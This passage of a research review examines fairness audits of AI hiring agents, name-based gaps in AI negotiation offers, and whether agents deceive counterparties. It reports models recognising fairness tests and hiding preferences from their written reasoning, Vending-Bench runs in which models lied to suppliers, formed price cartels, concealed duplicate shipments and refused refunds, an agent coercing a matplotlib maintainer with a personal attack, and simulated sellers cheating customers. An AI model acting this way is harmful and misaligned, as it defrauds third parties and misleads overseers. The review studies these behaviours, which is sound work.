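Finding no difference is only informative if the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but could not distinguish either from zero. The effects in dispute are about that small, so this check alone can't settle the dispute.

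Equivalence tests provide better evidence. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then checks whether all plausible values of the difference fall below that limit. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking as their limits. For hiring ratings, the data ruled out a gap between Black and white names larger than 0.084 points, just inside the limit. The original sample of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a gap of Lukk's size, but after 3,000 more requests, the data ruled out any gap larger than 0.052 places. Vohra and Ravikiran disclosed that they decided to add these requests after seeing the first result, and they kept them out of the 36 planned comparisons.

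The rankings in lending and triage could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. The bound for hiring rankings does not rule out that penalty either, because it compares Black names with white ones and Lukk's penalty fell on Asian names. A slight advantage for Black names in the ratings is quite plausible. The estimated advantage was 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, and neither interval included zero before the correction for multiple comparisons.

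The yes-or-no results rest on only 12 profiles per domain, few of which may have been borderline for a given model. Gao and colleagues used a much larger set of job advertisements, so names had many more chances to affect the results. The null result is good evidence that these five models have no large preference based on the name on an otherwise identical application, but it does not show that they treat everyone equally.

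It also doesn't explain Lukk's own finding. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's aid requests on their five models, both effects were in the same directions as in the original, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm them. The reversal may come from something about the aid requests, or it may depend partly on whether a model can declare a tie.

### Models that recognise a test

A fairness test can fail if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Lukk also asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. Nearly every model gave equal shares when the requests were identical apart from names suggesting different races. When the requests described different situations, equal shares almost disappeared, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

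Lukk suggests that the models may have detected the audit and given the socially desirable answer. Or they may have been responding to a pattern familiar from their training data, which probably contains similar bias tests. A more charitable explanation is that equal shares are correct when nothing relevant differs, but that would not explain why the racial gap grew when the comparison was less obvious.

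Vohra and Ravikiran found that models do recognise obvious fairness tests. When shown their own earlier requests and asked to choose the purpose from a list, the models identified every ranking of identical applications under racially distinct names as a fairness test. They had also tied the candidates every time, which leaves a researcher no difference to measure. But they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie does not prove that a model is hiding a racial preference.

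How often models appear to recognize a fairness test also depends on how researchers ask. When models picked from a list of possible purposes that included "fairness test", they chose it for 70% of the disguised rankings, but also for 74% of similar rankings with no demographic contrast. Asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised rankings fairness tests. The list was suggesting the answer, and the disguise seems to work.

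Models can recognise other kinds of tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. But a model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

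Realistic detail can change a test's result even if the model never detects that it is being tested. According to Morla and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias removed hiring disparities in simple tests but stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that in those realistic tests, the models favoured women and Black candidates without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An employer who read that reasoning would not have found the preference.

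### The order of the candidates

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. These estimates are too uncertain to show that order matters more, but it matters at least about as much as any demographic effect they measured.

An order effect can easily be mistaken for discrimination. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, described pairs of equally qualified candidates to six models, explicitly stating each candidate's race, sex and other traits. For hiring decisions, the models had to pick one candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to favour candidates from historically privileged groups, but the researchers had always listed those candidates first. When they reversed the order, they found that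 all six models favoured whoever came first. When they averaged the results over both orders, all six leaned toward the candidate from the marginalised group.

Being listed first can help or hurt a candidate. Roy and colleagues tested four models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly stronger. All four picked the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the weaker candidate more than half the time when the stronger one came first. By contrast, *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models are better at finding the right résumé when it is near the start of a list.

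Because the direction varies, an employer can't apply a standard correction. The employer has to show the agent the candidates in several orders and average the results. Order can also become a fairness problem itself. If a system sorts applicants by surname, the same people may gain or lose every time, and surnames are not evenly distributed across ethnic groups.

### What a name carries besides race

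Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they inferred from the 30 names in the benchmark. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged Black-sounding names to be lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and white-sounding names in none. In 95% of ratings, they assumed that people with Hispanic names were born abroad. If a model gives "Lakisha Washington" a lower score, the cause may be race, social class or both, and changing the name alone can't separate them. The applicant loses out either way, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to prove racial discrimination or correct its cause.

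How easy a name is to pronounce could affect the results. The volunteers found white men's names the second hardest of the six groups to pronounce, partly because of "Geoffrey Schroeder". Morla and colleagues removed everyone with that surname and recalculated the four significant results. White men's names still scored lowest in three of them, so pronunciation probably doesn't fully explain their low scores.

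Tests that signal identity in different ways can reach different conclusions about the same model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names with dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements of race and sex. It studies how models treat their own users, but the same problem could arise with applicants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which applicants' prose revealed their demographic identity even in anonymised résumés.

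Name audits also miss how group membership shapes the rest of a real résumé. Someone's background may affect which school they attended, where they live and whether they have career gaps. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting demographic details into ready-made résumés breaks these connections. Such an audit can detect a model that reacts to names, but not one that disadvantages women by marking down career breaks. Names also signal disability poorly, and AgentFairBench does not test age.

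### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that handles a vacancy may search for candidates, write to them, ask questions, score the answers and draw up a shortlist. Small differences between groups can add up across these stages. Suppose that 90% of one group and 85% of another pass each of four stages. The ratio of the pass rates at each stage is about 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio after all four is about 0.80, right at the threshold. Differences at separate stages could also cancel out, so you can't learn much about the final result by testing one stage.

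Equal final results can also hide unequal treatment. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026), which examines hiring systems made of several agents with different roles, finds that some groups can face heavier burdens earlier in the process even when outcomes are balanced. One applicant might have to answer three rounds of questions to get the interview that another gets after one. AgentFairBench comes closest to measuring this when it records how often a model asks for more information. Morla and colleagues found no significant differences between groups, but the model never received the information it asked for, so they could not see how it would have used it.

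Vohra and Ravikiran also had models submit decisions through function calls, the structured messages that agents use to operate other software. This made no difference to the results, which suggests that the message format isn't a source of bias. But each decision was still a single step. Testing every agent separately may not be enough either. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation of credit scoring by several agents in which bias emerged that couldn't be attributed to any one agent.

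### What a sound audit needs

An employer should test the system it will actually use, with the same model version, instructions, answer format and cut-off score. Cut-offs do not carry over between models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. A three-point gap may therefore change many people's outcomes under one model and none under another.

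The test also has to be large enough to detect the gap the employer cares about. If names change the answer in 5% of matched pairs, detecting a gap of one percentage point with 80% probability takes roughly 3,900 independent pairs. For studies of scores, Morla and colleagues recommend at least 36 profiles, with three identical requests for each version to measure noise. Cost is a minor obstacle, since they paid about $2.20 for 1,080 decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5.

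Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats, planting a known disparity, and checking that every group received equally good applications. They learned the value of the last check from their own mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than white ones, but a flaw in how they assigned names had put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the new wording had close to zero effect. A test should also disguise the comparison and vary the order of candidates, because an obvious comparison or a fixed order can produce a result that has little to do with the applicants' race or sex.

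Even a good laboratory audit is only a preliminary check, and Morla and colleagues warn against treating a pass as clearance to use a system. Once an agent is handling real applications, the employer also needs to compare outcomes across groups at each stage, as some legally required audits do for selection rates. This requires records of everyone the agent shortlisted, rejected or never contacted.

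## Do agents offer people different terms depending on who they are?

Salinas and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 suggested different opening offers depending on the seller's name. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether current models do this over a whole negotiation. The best evidence on complete negotiations still comes from studies of human car dealers.

### How car dealers treated different buyers

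Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, analysed 306 visits by 38 trained testers to 153 randomly chosen dealerships in the Chicago area. Two testers went to each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model of car. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. All were aged 28 to 32, with similar education, clothes and rented cars, and none knew the study was about discrimination.

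The testers also followed a script. They waited for the dealer's first price and replied with an offer close to what the car had cost the dealer. After that, some testers made each new offer halfway between their last offer and the dealer's, while others raised their offer by 20% of the gap between it and the sticker price. The test ended when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to continue.

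Dealers first quoted white men about $1,019 above cost, and their final quotes to them were $564 above cost. Black men's first quotes were $935 higher than white men's, and their final quotes were $1,101 higher. For Black women, the gap with white men grew from $318 to about $410. White women's quotes were roughly $100 higher than white men's at both stages, a difference that could be due to chance. In 43.5% of the pairs, the white man's first quote was lower than the other tester's final quote, which took an average of 45 minutes of bargaining to reach.

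Only five Black men took part, so the exact ranking of the groups is uncertain. Ayres (1995) describes a smaller Chicago test from 1991 in which Black women faced the highest markups, more than three times those of white men.

Sales records show smaller gaps than the audits. Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, in *Consumer Information and Price Discrimination*, found that Black and Hispanic buyers who bought offline paid about 2% more than others. Differences in income, education and search costs explained 65% of that premium. Goldberg's 1996 analysis of a national spending survey found no significant difference. These results are consistent with the audits, because sales records show what people paid after some had shopped around or walked away from a bad quote, while audits show what dealers quote to people who behave identically.

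The race of the dealership's owner or salesperson made no detectable difference to the gaps. The data did not strongly support any single explanation, but Ayres and Siegelman thought dealers might be guessing how much each buyer would pay, which AI agents have the same incentive to do.

### What models offered for a bicycle, a car and a house

Salinas and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the user was buying and the named person was selling. They asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 how many dollars the user should offer first. They used 40 names, ten for each combination of race (Black or white) and sex, and sent every request 100 times.

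Each request had one of three levels of information. The first named only the type of item. The second added a description, such as "2015 Honda Accord". The third also gave an outside estimate of the item's value, such as $15,000 from Kelley Blue Book, an American guide to used-car prices. The table shows GPT-4's average suggestions.

| Item | Information given | Black names | White names | Women's names | Men's names |
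|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | None | $74 | $154 | $71 | $156 |
| Bicycle | Description | $338 | $342 | $334 | $345 |
| Bicycle | Description and $500 estimate | $394 | $394 | $393 | $395 |
| Car | None | $16,410 | $18,718 | $17,357 | $17,770 |
| Car | Description | $8,175 | $8,199 | $8,096 | $8,278 |
| Car | Description and $15,000 estimate | $12,315 | $12,461 | $12,409 | $12,367 |
| House | None | $351,640 | $348,488 | $327,982 | $372,145 |
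| House | Description | $275,710 | $302,528 | $294,703 | $283,536 |
| House | Description and $500,000 estimate | $449,412 | $449,675 | $449,525 | $449,562 |

Without details about the item, GPT-4 suggested an opening offer $2,308 lower for a car when the seller had a Black-sounding name. For a bicycle, it suggested an average of $226 when the name suggested a white man and $61 when it suggested a Black woman. Its offers for a house showed no clear racial gap, but were about $44,000 lower for women than for men.

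These gaps may have arisen because GPT-4 predicted that Black sellers would accept less for the same item, or because it associated some names with cheaper items. A request that mentions only "a bicycle" doesn't specify its value, so either explanation is possible, and the seller gets the same low offer in both cases.

### What a low opening offer costs the seller

Suppose a buyer opens at $7,000, the seller asks for $9,000, and they split the difference at $8,000. If the buyer had opened at $6,000, they would have settled at $7,500. Under this rule, each dollar off the opening offer saves the buyer 50 cents and costs the seller the same amount.

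Opening offers seem to matter when models negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over ten terms of a car deal, including price, delivery date and warranty. The final agreement depended much more on the first price named than on how much each side cared about each term. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found that first offers strongly predicted final agreements.

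A low offer can hurt the user too, if the seller takes offence and walks away. The user may also lose money when the model favours the seller. If $61 is a sensible opening offer for an unspecified bicycle, offering white men $226 wastes the user's money.

### How a price estimate narrows the gap

Describing the item reduced the racial gap to $4 for the bicycle and $24 for the car, but created a gap of almost $27,000 for the house. Although all the sellers were offering the same three-bedroom house in Austin, Texas, GPT-4's responses sometimes included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. The house description gave the model more detail on which to base a stereotype. It also reversed the gender gap, so that women's names drew the higher offers.

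When GPT-4 was given an estimate of the item's value, the remaining racial gaps were zero for the bicycle, $146 for the car and $263 for the house. It seems to have subtracted a fairly standard discount from the estimate, about 21% for the bicycle, 17% for the car and 10% for the house, so the name had little influence.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, behaved similarly. When given no details, it suggested $2,271 less for cars and $10,341 less for houses if the seller had a Black-sounding name. A description removed the gap for cars but not for houses. With an estimate, the gap for houses was $1,917, or 0.4% of the price. Salinas and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in four other models of that period.

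Information about the item can matter far more than the name. GPT-4 suggested an opening offer of about $8,200 when it had a description of the car but no estimate, and about $12,400 when it also had the estimate. Omitting the estimate therefore lowered the offer to every seller by roughly $4,200, while the racial gap in the same requests was $24.

This works only if the estimate is fair. If a valuation service already undervalues houses in Black neighbourhoods, a standard discount passes the error on to the seller. A test that changes only the name would not detect that error.

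### Salaries, games and investments

In the same study, GPT-4 suggested first salary offers for named job candidates. For lawyers, it suggested $3,638 less for women than for men when the prompt gave no other details, and $5,235 less when the prompt included the candidate's age and experience. When the prompt also included a salary of $128,000 in the candidate's last job, GPT-4 suggested $605 more for women. The racial gaps were less consistent. For example, when the prompt gave no other details, GPT-4 suggested $1,340 more for Black software developers than for white ones.

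A previous salary works like a price estimate but is less neutral. If a woman's last employer underpaid her, an offer based on that salary repeats the underpayment.

Some studies have used economic games instead. In *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024) asked three small open models to predict how much of $10 "Ms. Lopez" would pass to "Mr. Tsosie", who would receive triple that amount and could send some back. The predictions changed when the titles and surnames did. The models were predicting what other people would do, so the results are better evidence of their stereotypes than of how they would treat a counterparty.

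*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested offers more directly, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Google's small Gemma-7B model offered between 46% and 48% of the sum on average, regardless of either player's sex.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested more recent models on start-up funding. Models from five companies decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. For the same pitch, every model gave more on average to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, but the results show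 that current models still offer people different amounts depending on who they are. The models made a single decision, with no bargaining.

Facchini also found that such test results go out of date. A year later, GPT-4.1 showed a different pattern under the same version name, and its university premium had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The dollar gaps that Salinas and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to today's models. The gaps may even have reversed, since several newer models slightly favour Black names when they screen applicants.

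### What happens over a whole negotiation

Recent experiments run full negotiations, but they vary the language or the mood rather than the counterparty's identity. In November 2026, Eom and Khandwekar had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over 12 second-hand items and rentals, in English and in Korean (*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, 2026). The items, target prices and rules were the same in both languages, but the agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

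The Korean deals were also better for buyers. If a buyer hoped to pay $7,000 and a seller hoped to get $9,000, the average English deal would be about $8,030 and the average Korean deal about $7,530. Some of this difference may arise because the Korean average includes the kinds of deals that would have collapsed in English. But sellers conceded more in Korean even when the researchers counted failed negotiations too. When they repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3.7 Flash, sellers again conceded more in Korean, though the difference in deal prices was smaller and less certain.

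This is not yet evidence that agents treat Korean speakers worse. The two agents always switched languages together, so the sellers' losses could come from the buyer's agent pressing harder or the seller's agent giving in more easily. The researchers also translated the agents' instructions, and an instruction to be "headstrong" may be stronger in one language than the other.

Older models don't show a consistent disadvantage for sellers in languages other than English. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati with four models, including GPT-4o. In a game about dividing 100 units, the first player's opening offer averaged 43 in English and 38 in Punjabi. But in a buying and selling game, language didn't significantly affect how the two sides shared the gains.

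The buyer's mood can also change the terms. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), angry buyers won steep concessions from sellers but almost never closed a deal, while happy buyers won smaller concessions and closed more often. If agents respond to tone, they might also respond to a dialect or writing style that they associate with a particular group, but the experiment did not test this.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tests selling agents that set a separate price for each customer. It identifies customers only by ID number, so that the results reflect pricing skill and not discrimination. The benchmark therefore can't show what the agents would charge customers with names.

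### Whether an agent can hide who its user is

A buyer could try to avoid unequal prices by sending an agent that reveals nothing about her. *Private Again* (2026) argues that this would stop most modern price discrimination, which depends on data about an identifiable buyer. For example, a shop cannot charge her more for living in a certain postcode if her agent doesn't disclose where she lives.

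In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a buyer's agent shop for headphones on behalf of invented people, such as a consultant who travels often. Each description suggested how much the person would pay, from $50 to $500, without stating a figure. A second model then estimated the buyer's limit from the agent's conversation with a seller. The estimate rose by a dollar for each extra dollar the buyer would pay.

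Removing every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation barely helped. The estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the way the agent shopped revealed information about the buyer. For example, an agent for someone on a tight budget might think hard about a $40 difference that a consultant's agent would ignore. When the agent had only a secret budget and no description of the buyer, the estimate rose by just 21 cents per dollar.

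No seller in the experiment used these estimates to set prices, and the study looked at wealth, not race or sex. But if a seller did use them, groups with different average incomes could face different average prices, even if the seller never learned anyone's name.

### Bias against the counterparty or against the user

Many negotiation studies measure bias against the agent's own user rather than against third parties. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested salary coaching from four models, with 80,000 requests in its main experiment, and found that the models suggested higher salary requests to men than to equally qualified women. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also compared salary advice for different kinds of users. In both studies, the person who may lose money is the one the model is advising. In the salary test by Salinas and colleagues, the model advised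 the employer, so the woman who got a low offer was a third party.

A biased agent can lower a woman's pay by giving her bad advice when she is the user, or by making her a low offer when she is the counterparty. A user who gets bad advice has a reason to switch agents, and the developer has a reason to fix the problem. But a low offer to a counterparty may save the user money, so neither the user nor the developer has much reason to look for it.

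The two biases can also add up. Suppose a seller's agent would normally ask for $9,000, a buyer's agent would offer $7,000, and they would split the difference at $8,000. If both agents underestimate the seller because of her name and each lowers its figure by $500, she would get $7,500. A study of either agent alone would find only half of her loss.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test how agents treat counterparties by repeating the car-dealer study with an AI agent in the dealer's place. The agent would buy or sell for a user, and each counterparty would follow the same script under a randomly assigned name. The script is necessary because if another model played the counterparty freely, the name might change that model's bargaining too, and nobody could tell which side had caused the difference. Tests of dialect would need two versions of the script, and people would have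 to check that both meant the same thing.

Such a study would have to follow each negotiation to the end, because much of the problem may not appear in the opening offers. The dealers' gap for Black women grew during bargaining, and the Korean and English buyers made nearly identical first offers before their negotiations diverged. The study would also need to count failed negotiations, since an average of completed deals leaves out anyone the agent drove away. Running each negotiation with and without a price estimate would show whether the estimate still protects sellers once bargaining begins.

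If final prices varied about as much as the dealers' final profits on white men did, with a standard deviation of around $700, the study would need roughly 770 negotiations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $100 gap. Running that many would take modest effort with software, though it would be a huge undertaking with human testers.

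## Do agents deceive or exploit counterparties to win for the user?

Some of the newest models lie to suppliers when their job is to make money, but the most profitable model in the main business simulation never lied. One model playing an expert seller cheated nearly every customer it could, but it became mostly honest when researchers added a sentence telling it to care about fairness.

### Withholding, bluffing, lying and exploiting

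Suppose a car owner would accept as little as $7,000, and a buyer asks the owner's agent for the lowest price. If the agent replies that it would rather hear an offer, it withholds this reservation price without misleading the buyer. If it says the owner won't go below $8,500, it is bluffing, which means misrepresenting what its own side will accept. If it invents a rival offer of $8,400, it is lying about a fact. If it notices that the buyer knows little about cars and sells her a $600 rust treatment the car doesn't need, it is exploiting her ignorance. An agent can also exploit need, by holding out for more from someone who must have a car by Monday.

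Buyers can defend themselves better against some of these tactics than others. Most people expect some bluffing about limits, and a buyer can test a bluff by walking away, but she can't easily check whether a rival offer exists. Exploitation is even harder to notice, because a buyer who doesn't know what she needs may never find out that she paid for something useless. The ethics of bluffing are disputed, but most of the misconduct researchers have recorded is factual lies and exploitation, which are harder to excuse.

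### Invented quotes and duplicate shipments

*Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model buys stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, built the test to see whether models can manage a long task, but it also shows how they treat suppliers and customers.

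Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each model ran a vending business on its own six times, starting with $500. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning showed it had made the number up.

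All three models lied to suppliers by that standard. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The current supplier had refused to go that low. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the lie may have cost it up to 35 cents a can. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's charges. It also said that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted several months.

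Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 for soft drinks to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the wholesaler was charging $2.45.

The models took advantage of suppliers' mistakes as well. GPT-6 Sol kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A supplier that sends an order twice may not find out unless the customer mentions it.

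### How the models treated rivals and customers

In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. According to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, the prompt in an earlier Arena test included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel with its competitors, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. It had also steered competitors toward expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. When competitors were desperate for stock, it exploited their need by selling them chocolate bars at a considerable markup.

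Models can also break their agreements with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of the same test, in which every model was buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 so that it could take their customers.

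That behaviour is hard to score. Sol deceived its rivals, but the agreement it broke was for price-fixing, and customers benefit when such agreements collapse. A single measure of "misconduct toward third parties" would hide the conflict between rivals' and customers' interests.

None of the three models that Andon Labs tested in September colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Customers still did badly, because Opus 5.5 refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests.

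### Whether newer models behave better

Newer models have not become steadily more honest. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published in May 2026, three earlier Claude models had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but did neither of the other two things. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported worse behavior from Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a nonexistent cheaper distributor and planned to make a rival depend on Fable 5 for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

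OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. GPT-5.5 cited accurate prices to suppliers, and GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to a supplier. The earlier models' clean record was only with suppliers, since GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement with a rival.

GPT-6 Astra also made the most money, averaging $15,515. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235. A model can therefore do very well without lying. The fake soda quote did get Opus 5.5 a lower price, but the comparison can't show how much lying earns, because the models also differ in skill. Measuring that would require running the same model with and without the option to lie.

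These results come from a handful of simulated runs. The instructions also invite hard dealing, since the version given to Opus 4.7 told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. But a user who writes "get me the best price you can" is asking for much the same thing, and the model's email to a simulated supplier would mislead a real one. Both points weaken the argument that a model which treats the simulation as a game is no more dishonest than a person who lies while playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players often break promises.

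At least one serious case has occurred outside a simulation. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent used coercion rather than deception, but its target was a third party who had only got in the way of its task.

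### Sellers who know what the customer needs

A driver who takes a noisy car to a garage often can't tell whether it needs a new gearbox or a tightened bolt, even after the repair. Economists call such services credence goods because the customer has to take the seller's word for what she needs, which gives the seller plenty of opportunity to exploit her ignorance.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market using GPT-5.1 for both sellers and customers. Four sellers competed for four customers. Each customer had a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers knew which. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and fixed only the minor problem. A customer gained 10 if the treatment worked and nothing if it failed, but paid either way. Customers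 who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

Sellers could cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to someone with a serious problem. Overtreatment means giving the expensive one to someone with a minor problem. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

Cheating is tempting because the margins are so different. If a seller charges 8 for the expensive treatment, it earns 8 − 6 = 2 by treating a serious problem properly. It earns 8 − 2 = 6 by giving the cheap treatment and sending the same bill. A customer who expects this has an even chance of gaining 10 − p and of losing p, where p is the price on the bill, so her expected payoff is:

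½(10 − p) + ½(−p) = 5 − p

At a price of 8 she expects to lose 3, so she should stay out. Since prices were whole numbers, entering was worthwhile only at 3 or less.

Erlei and Meub gave the sellers either no objective or one of three: maximise their own earnings, care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or maximise the two sides' combined earnings. In one-round markets, sellers with no objective and those told to maximise their own earnings always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Their customers all stayed away, so nobody gained from trade.

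When the markets ran for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered, but the cheating continued. The table compares these longer markets with an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in which people played under almost the same rules. "Identifiable" means customers could recognise a seller who had treated them before.

| Sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous | Overcharging, anonymous | Undertreatment, identifiable | Overcharging, identifiable |
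|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 73% | 79% | 64% | 62% |
| AI, no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| AI, own earnings | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 95.4% |
| AI, fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 20.6% |
| AI, combined earnings | 6.4% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 7.0% |

The overcharging figures for sellers with no objective are doubtful. They suggest that these sellers overcharged much more when customers could identify them, but Erlei and Meub's regression analysis suggests they overcharged slightly less. The undertreatment figures don't have this problem.

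Human sellers also cheated a great deal. The main difference was that people varied, while the agents cheated either nearly always or hardly ever, depending on their objective. A business that tells such an agent nothing about honesty might therefore get a seller that undertreats almost everyone. The experiment may overstate this risk, because its instructions reminded sellers that they had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem and told them to find a strategy and plan ahead.

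Low prices offset some of the harm. Customers of anonymous sellers with no objective earned 1.61 per round, about what they would have earned by staying out, while customers in the human experiment earned 1.21. Customers did worst with selfish sellers they could identify, earning 0.87 per round, yet they kept coming back once prices were low enough. The buying agents looked at the price and ignored the seller's incentives, so sending an agent would have given a real customer little protection.

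Letting customers see which treatment they received, and requiring sellers to bill for that treatment, didn't help much either. In theory, an honest seller could prove good faith by charging 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, because it would earn 1 either way and have no reason to cheat. The agents mostly failed to use or look for this signal. Under this rule, the undertreatment rate among anonymous sellers was 53% for people and 100% for agents with no objective. A rule that sellers must solve the problem worked better in single-round markets. It ended undertreatment by definition and brought every customer into the market, although sellers without a fairness or combined-earnings objective still overcharged when they could.

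Even sellers told to care about equality sometimes overtreated customers, selling an expensive repair when a cheap one would have worked. A cheap repair that works leaves the customer with a larger gain than an expensive one, so overtreating made the two sides' gains more equal. Sellers told to maximise combined earnings lost money on average, so few businesses would choose that objective.

### When users want cheating without asking for it

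A business could instruct its agent to be fair, but might prefer one that cheats without being asked. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested whether delegation makes people more willing to cheat. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 paid four cents extra. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, instructing it in one of three ways.

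| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose honest, partly inflated or always-six examples | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

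In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did gave almost identical results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to know she is cheating, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine.

Letting users write instructions for agents could limit cheating or allow it, depending on what they write. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. They also asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. But a user could also write "maximise profit", which is as vague about cheating as the dial.

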